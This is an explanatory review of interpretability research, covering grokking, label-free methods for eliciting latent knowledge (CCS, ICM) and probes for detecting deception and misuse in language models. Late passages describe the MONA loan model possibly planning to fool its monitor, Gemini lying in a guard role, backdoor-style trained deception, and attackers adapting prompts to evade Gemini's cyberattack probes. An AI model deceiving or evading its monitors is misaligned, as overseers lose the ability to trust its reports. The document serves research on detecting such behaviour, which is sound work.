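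Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding error causes some failures to grok. In the usual 32-bit format, adding much less than a ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Without weight decay, a network that has memorised its data keeps scaling up its logits until the wrong answers' contribution to the softmax sum is rounded away. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the right answer no longer produces a gradient, and learning stops. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a formula that avoids this, networks grokked without weight decay, and again their norms rose. When they removed the part of each training step that only scales the existing weights, the networks generalised without the usual delay.

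They concluded that weight decay helps mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors that follow. This is an alternative to circuit efficiency as an explanation of why weight decay helps. But neither scaling nor rounding obviously explains ungrokking, in which a network that can add returns to memorising below a certain number of examples, whatever the strength of weight decay. Varma's team had also used 64-bit numbers, which reduce the rounding problem, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) note in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*.

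Barron and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reused Varma's set-up for sums modulo 31. They traced the slingshots to the same rounding error and corrected the formula. The spikes disappeared, average test accuracy rose from 94% to 100%, and the networks grokked sooner. At least with weight decay, slingshots therefore hindered grokking rather than causing it. They add that such extreme confidence is uncommon in large-scale training.

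The theory's choice of norm has needed the most revision. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties, such as one on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. These penalties also produced grokking, often while the ordinary (Euclidean) norm grew. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty, so halving the strength doubles the delay.

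Their results undermine the Euclidean norm as a general measure of progress towards generalisation, but they are consistent with the broader idea that training favours whichever solution incurs the smaller penalty, whatever that penalty measures. Varma's paper had suggested that its argument might also apply to other penalties. He told Filan that he would like to see work on other kinds of efficiency, such as using fewer parameters or resisting interference from other circuits. He agreed that the theory also predicts ungrokking in those cases, which would be a good test of it.

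Delayed generalisation may not have a single cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), which analyses a simplified case mathematically, warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

### From arithmetic to language models

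Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, took up the idea of competing circuits most directly. They varied both network size and dataset size, and found that larger networks need less data to grok. On addition modulo 113, a network with a hidden size of 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. They also saw semi-grokking at every network size, over a range of about 1,000 examples. But these results are averages over 11 runs, so some of the intermediate scores could come from mixing runs that generalised with runs that didn't.

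In another experiment, they made the network memorise unrelated material while it learned arithmetic. The network then had to be about 1,570 times larger before it began to generalise. They suggest that something similar may explain why some abilities appear only in large language models, which have to store many facts while they learn general skills.

Varma and colleagues were more cautious about large models. They expected efficiency and learning speed to matter there too. But language involves many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in both respects, whereas sharp grokking requires two distinct groups of circuits with none in between.

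Later findings in language models are messier. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable, then looked for later gains on related benchmark questions. They found such delayed gains, but the timing differed between groups of data, and there was no moment at which the whole model grokked. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar lag for five grammatical phenomena in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. Because a grammatical rule may appear in many other sentences, the study could not hold the rule back for testing, as one can with sums, and instead divided the examples by how much the model had seen of them.

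Both use a looser definition of grokking than Power's. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a selection of smaller "expert" networks, and Li and colleagues found that different texts took increasingly similar routes after the model had memorised them. This suggests that the model was replacing separate memories with shared methods. But their evidence is about routes rather than parameter norms, so it doesn't show whether the model adopted the shared methods because they were more efficient in Varma's sense.

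## 2023: why label-free methods did not find what a language model knows

A language model's answers don't always match the information inside it. The model may repeat a popular misconception because people often write it, or give the answer its raters prefer. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, named the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

Varma explained the problem to Filan with the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. Suppose the video comes from a home security camera that a burglar has tampered with so that the picture looks normal. A good enough model would represent the tampering internally, but it would still predict a normal picture, because that is what the camera will show. The owner therefore can't use the predictions to find out whether the house is safe.

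One way to find out what a language model knows is to look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. People normally train the probe using statements they have labeled true or false. But the labels should record what the model knows, and people can only record what they know themselves or what they think the model knows. If a model knows more than people do, they can't supply labels for the questions that matter most.

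### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's beliefs without labels. They reasoned that these beliefs probably follow the laws of probability, so if the model gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it gives the negation 0.1. If few other things inside the model behave this way, searching for this pattern should find the beliefs.

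The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question appears in two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x+) and the other in "No" (x−), which together form a contrast pair. The experimenter runs both texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. Because every x+ ends in "Yes" and every x− ends in "No", the two groups of activations differ in a way that has nothing to do with truth. To remove this difference, the experimenter subtracts the average x+ activation from each x+ activation, divides by the group's standard deviation, and does the same for the x− group.

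The probe, *p*, takes a weighted sum of these normalised activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise this loss, summed over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The squared difference on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The term on the right is zero when either probability is 0, which discourages a probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns's team chose whichever made the probe more accurate than chance.

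Varma and his co-authors were excited about CCS at first. They wanted to use it to build a deception detector that would compare what a model knows with what it claims, and they spent a long time trying to make it work.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

For example, two probes could classify the same three questions, one by whether the true answer is yes and the other by whether the question begins with "Is".

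| Question | Truth probe: p(x+), p(x−) | "Is" probe: p(x+), p(x−) | Loss for each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is seven a prime number? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

In every pair the two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. Farquhar and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the same construction works for any division of the questions into two groups. Let *h* be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for those in the other, and set p(x+) = *h* and p(x−) = 1 − *h*. The left-hand term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The right-hand term is min{*h*, 1 − *h*}², which is also 0 because *h* is always 0 or 1. The probe's final answer is *h*.

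A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so they proved a second theorem that covers imperfect probes. Start with any probe and any division of the questions. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the division, replace both of its outputs with 1 minus their value. The new probe reproduces the division and has exactly the same loss as the old one. (The proof uses a corrected loss, because the original rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.)

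The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a weighted sum of activations can express them or that training would find them. Any success CCS has must therefore come from inductive biases that happen to favour truth, and experiments are needed to tell whether they do.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

The team tested T5-11B (an 11-billion-parameter model that Burns had also used), a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the much larger Chinchilla. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points (seeds). For comparison, they applied two standard methods that also need no labels to the difference between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

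In their first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. Other CCS probes followed neither the reviews nor the words, and Varma told Filan he wished he knew what they had found. Burns's team had trained ten probes each time and kept the one with the lowest loss, but Varma thought the probes with lower loss were the ones that had picked up the random words.

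A probe that only detected "Banana" would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same output. The probe has to respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". A weighted sum can't compute that combination from two separate features, so the model's activations must already contain it. Varma's explanation was that models compute many things jointly, and that subtracting averages removes the trace of "positive" but not its interaction with "Banana". Truth is also an interaction, between what the review expresses and which label follows it, so a normalisation that removed all such interactions would remove the truth as well.

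A stray "Banana" is unlikely in real data, so the team next added a character's opinion to the prompt. The prompt said that Alice, an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Mentioning her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5, but the instruction-tuned T5 needed more repetition.

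The authors admit in a footnote that they don't know whether the probe tracks what Alice believes or only detects whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is". This matters because their broader argument is about beliefs, and a word match is only a surface feature of the text, like the word "Banana" in the prompts.

Their third experiment, in which the task was to choose the topic of a short text, avoids that problem. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she was an anti-capitalist and refused to give that answer. She gave no opinion on the text to be classified. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though CCS did well on other topics. This is better evidence that a probe can follow a character, but PCA and k-means remained accurate, and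 the effect did not appear in either T5 model. Varma also acknowledged that such probes might be tracking the model's next word, since the prompts encourage it to continue in Alice's voice.

The remaining two experiments added no distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, with or without a "Professor Smith" to receive the instruction. The differences were less systematic in the other models. The authors argued that the wording shouldn't matter if the methods were detecting knowledge, but an instruction could change what the model works out. Even so, someone without labels couldn't tell which prompt to trust.

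Finally, CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than independent classifiers of the same accuracy would. The authors inferred that the consistency condition does little, since PCA ignores it. Scott Emmons had already found that PCA did about 97–98% as well as CCS in Burns's results. But he also pointed out that PCA doesn't really ignore consistency. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of the two texts in a pair. PCA looks for the direction that maximises

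Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

which is large when the scores are spread out, a kind of confidence, and when *a* rises as *b* falls, a kind of consistency. Varma found this plausible. If it is right, the agreement shows that CCS has no special advantage over PCA, but not that consistency is useless.

### The argument about future methods

Filan defended the approach by arguing that truth should be salient, meaning prominent in the activations. Most of what a sentence conveys is its content, and a model has reason to track whether that content is true, because someone who has just said something false may well say more false things. Varma agreed that this might hold for simple statements, but said that if the text suggests a Republican speaker, what Republicans believe may matter more for predicting the next words than what is true.

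Filan also suggested adding conditions, such as requiring a probe to respect implication as well as negation. If it labels both A and "A implies B" as true, it must also label B as true. This would probably rule out Banana and Shed. Varma replied that the beliefs of a simulated character can satisfy the same conditions. A capable model may even represent, in detail, a world in which it is wrong about the statement being tested, since imagining that world is a useful way to reason.

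Burns had hoped that the features passing such tests would be few enough for people to check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

The team was over 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to carry out alignment strategies, and 70% confident of the same for the wider family of label-free methods based on consistency. Their lower confidence about the wider family seems right, because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss and the argument about simulated characters had little experimental support. The team had looked for cases where CCS picked out the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the team were still about 90–95% confident in their hypothesis, somewhat less than before the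 attempt.

Varma was more hopeful about probes trained partly with labels. He thought researchers could combine consistency conditions with labels for cases where the truth is known, and collect better labels whenever a probe failed. He expected this to work "pretty well up to some point". Beyond that point, a model might use concepts that have no short description in human language, and a simple probe might be unable to read them. Models might also represent truth differently from characters' beliefs, perhaps by computing it earlier or with shorter circuits, but he knew of no established difference.

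### Internal coherence maximization

The most direct reply was *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. ICM searches for labels that are *mutually predictable*, meaning the model can guess each one after seeing all the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct.

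ICM reached 91% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 63% for CCS and 92% for training on the correct labels. In judging solutions to school maths problems, ICM reached 77%, CCS 67% and training on the correct labels 78%. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels. They argued that mutual predictability overcomes the problem Farquhar's team had identified.

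ICM overcomes part of this problem. Labels assigned by coin toss no longer get a perfect score, because a model can't predict one from the others. But Alice's opinions are easy to predict once the pattern is clear, and they need not contradict each other, so ICM still depends on which coherent pattern is most salient to the model. An experiment in the ICM paper supports this. When the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

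*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends this dependence on the model by treating the pretrained model as a prior, a starting view of which answers are likely, and arguing that no better prior is available in practice. That is a good reason to expect such methods to work on average, but it is less reassuring where many people share a mistake, because the mistake will probably also be coherent under a model of human text.

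Some of ICM's advantage also shrank on closer examination. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that methods needing much less compute came close to it on several of the same datasets. On TruthfulQA, ICM's rule against contradictions had included information about which answers to a question shared the same correct label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the others. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop.

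Several of the same researchers then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). One test added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem, much like Alice's opinion. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy, while changing the tense of the solution made little difference. Another test used political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political stance. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the accuracy labels. This is close to Varma's Republican example, although the methods followed a political leaning rather than a group's mistaken beliefs.

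Canavan and colleagues tested a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. It feeds a model's answers back to it as examples, and had already produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. So nobody has shown that ICM itself fails these tests, but there is little reason to expect it to pass them.

They also tried something like Varma's partly supervised probes, by adding labelled examples from an easy task to the CCS training. This helped only sometimes. When the goal was to spot malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones, training a probe on the easy-task labels alone worked best. With the larger of two models, that probe scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no other method got above 0.75. Varma's proposal also involved adding new labels after each failure, which this experiment did not include.

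### The search for a test bed

Farquhar's team had called for test beds, sets of cases where researchers already know what a model knows and can check whether a method finds it. Researchers can make one by training a fact or a habit into a model, but this kind of training may leave traces that make the test too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can reveal the subject. A method might therefore find planted knowledge because of these traces, yet fail to find knowledge acquired in ordinary training.

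The meaning of the labels can also be unclear. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. One of their doubtful cases is the loan model from *MONA*, which may have planned to fool its monitor or may only have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

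In another case, a prompt cast the model as a guard who hides a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the guard, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing its own posture and voice. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, in which case its false statement was not a lie.

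Training a model to deceive doesn't establish what it knows. A model that learns to give a wrong answer whenever it sees a trigger may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Labels for what a model knows therefore remain hard to get, and a test bed requires them as much as a probe does.

### Sparse autoencoders and labelled probes

In a July 2024 talk about the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Varma asked whether research into networks' internal mechanisms could find a structural difference between truth and other features that pass consistency checks. By then he was working on sparse autoencoders, a possible tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. It learns these features without labels, and researchers then try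 to work out what each one represents. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science.

Two of Varma's papers that year proposed better ways to build sparse autoencoders. Training usually keeps the number of active features small by penalising their total strength, which also makes the active features weaker than they should be. Gated autoencoders avoid this by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and penalising only the first computation. JumpReLU autoencoders set a feature to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold and otherwise leave it unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active features. *Gemma Scope* released JumpReLU autoencoders.

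The team's later assessment of autoencoders was mostly negative. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Partly for this reason, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Shah was an author of that report, but Varma was not. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), that simpler methods could match autoencoders on several probing tasks. They did not rule out other uses, and neither study tested whether autoencoders could separate truth from a character's beliefs.

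In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), meanwhile, Kramár, Engels and colleagues used labelled examples to train probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Their best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that checks each prompt, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model reduced errors further, though the error bars were wide.

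People can recognise a request for help with a cyberattack, so training these probes doesn't require labels for what only the model knows. Distribution shift was still a serious problem. Earlier designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging could hide a harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues improved performance on long prompts by having the probe respond to the most suspicious part, but their methods did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to evade it.
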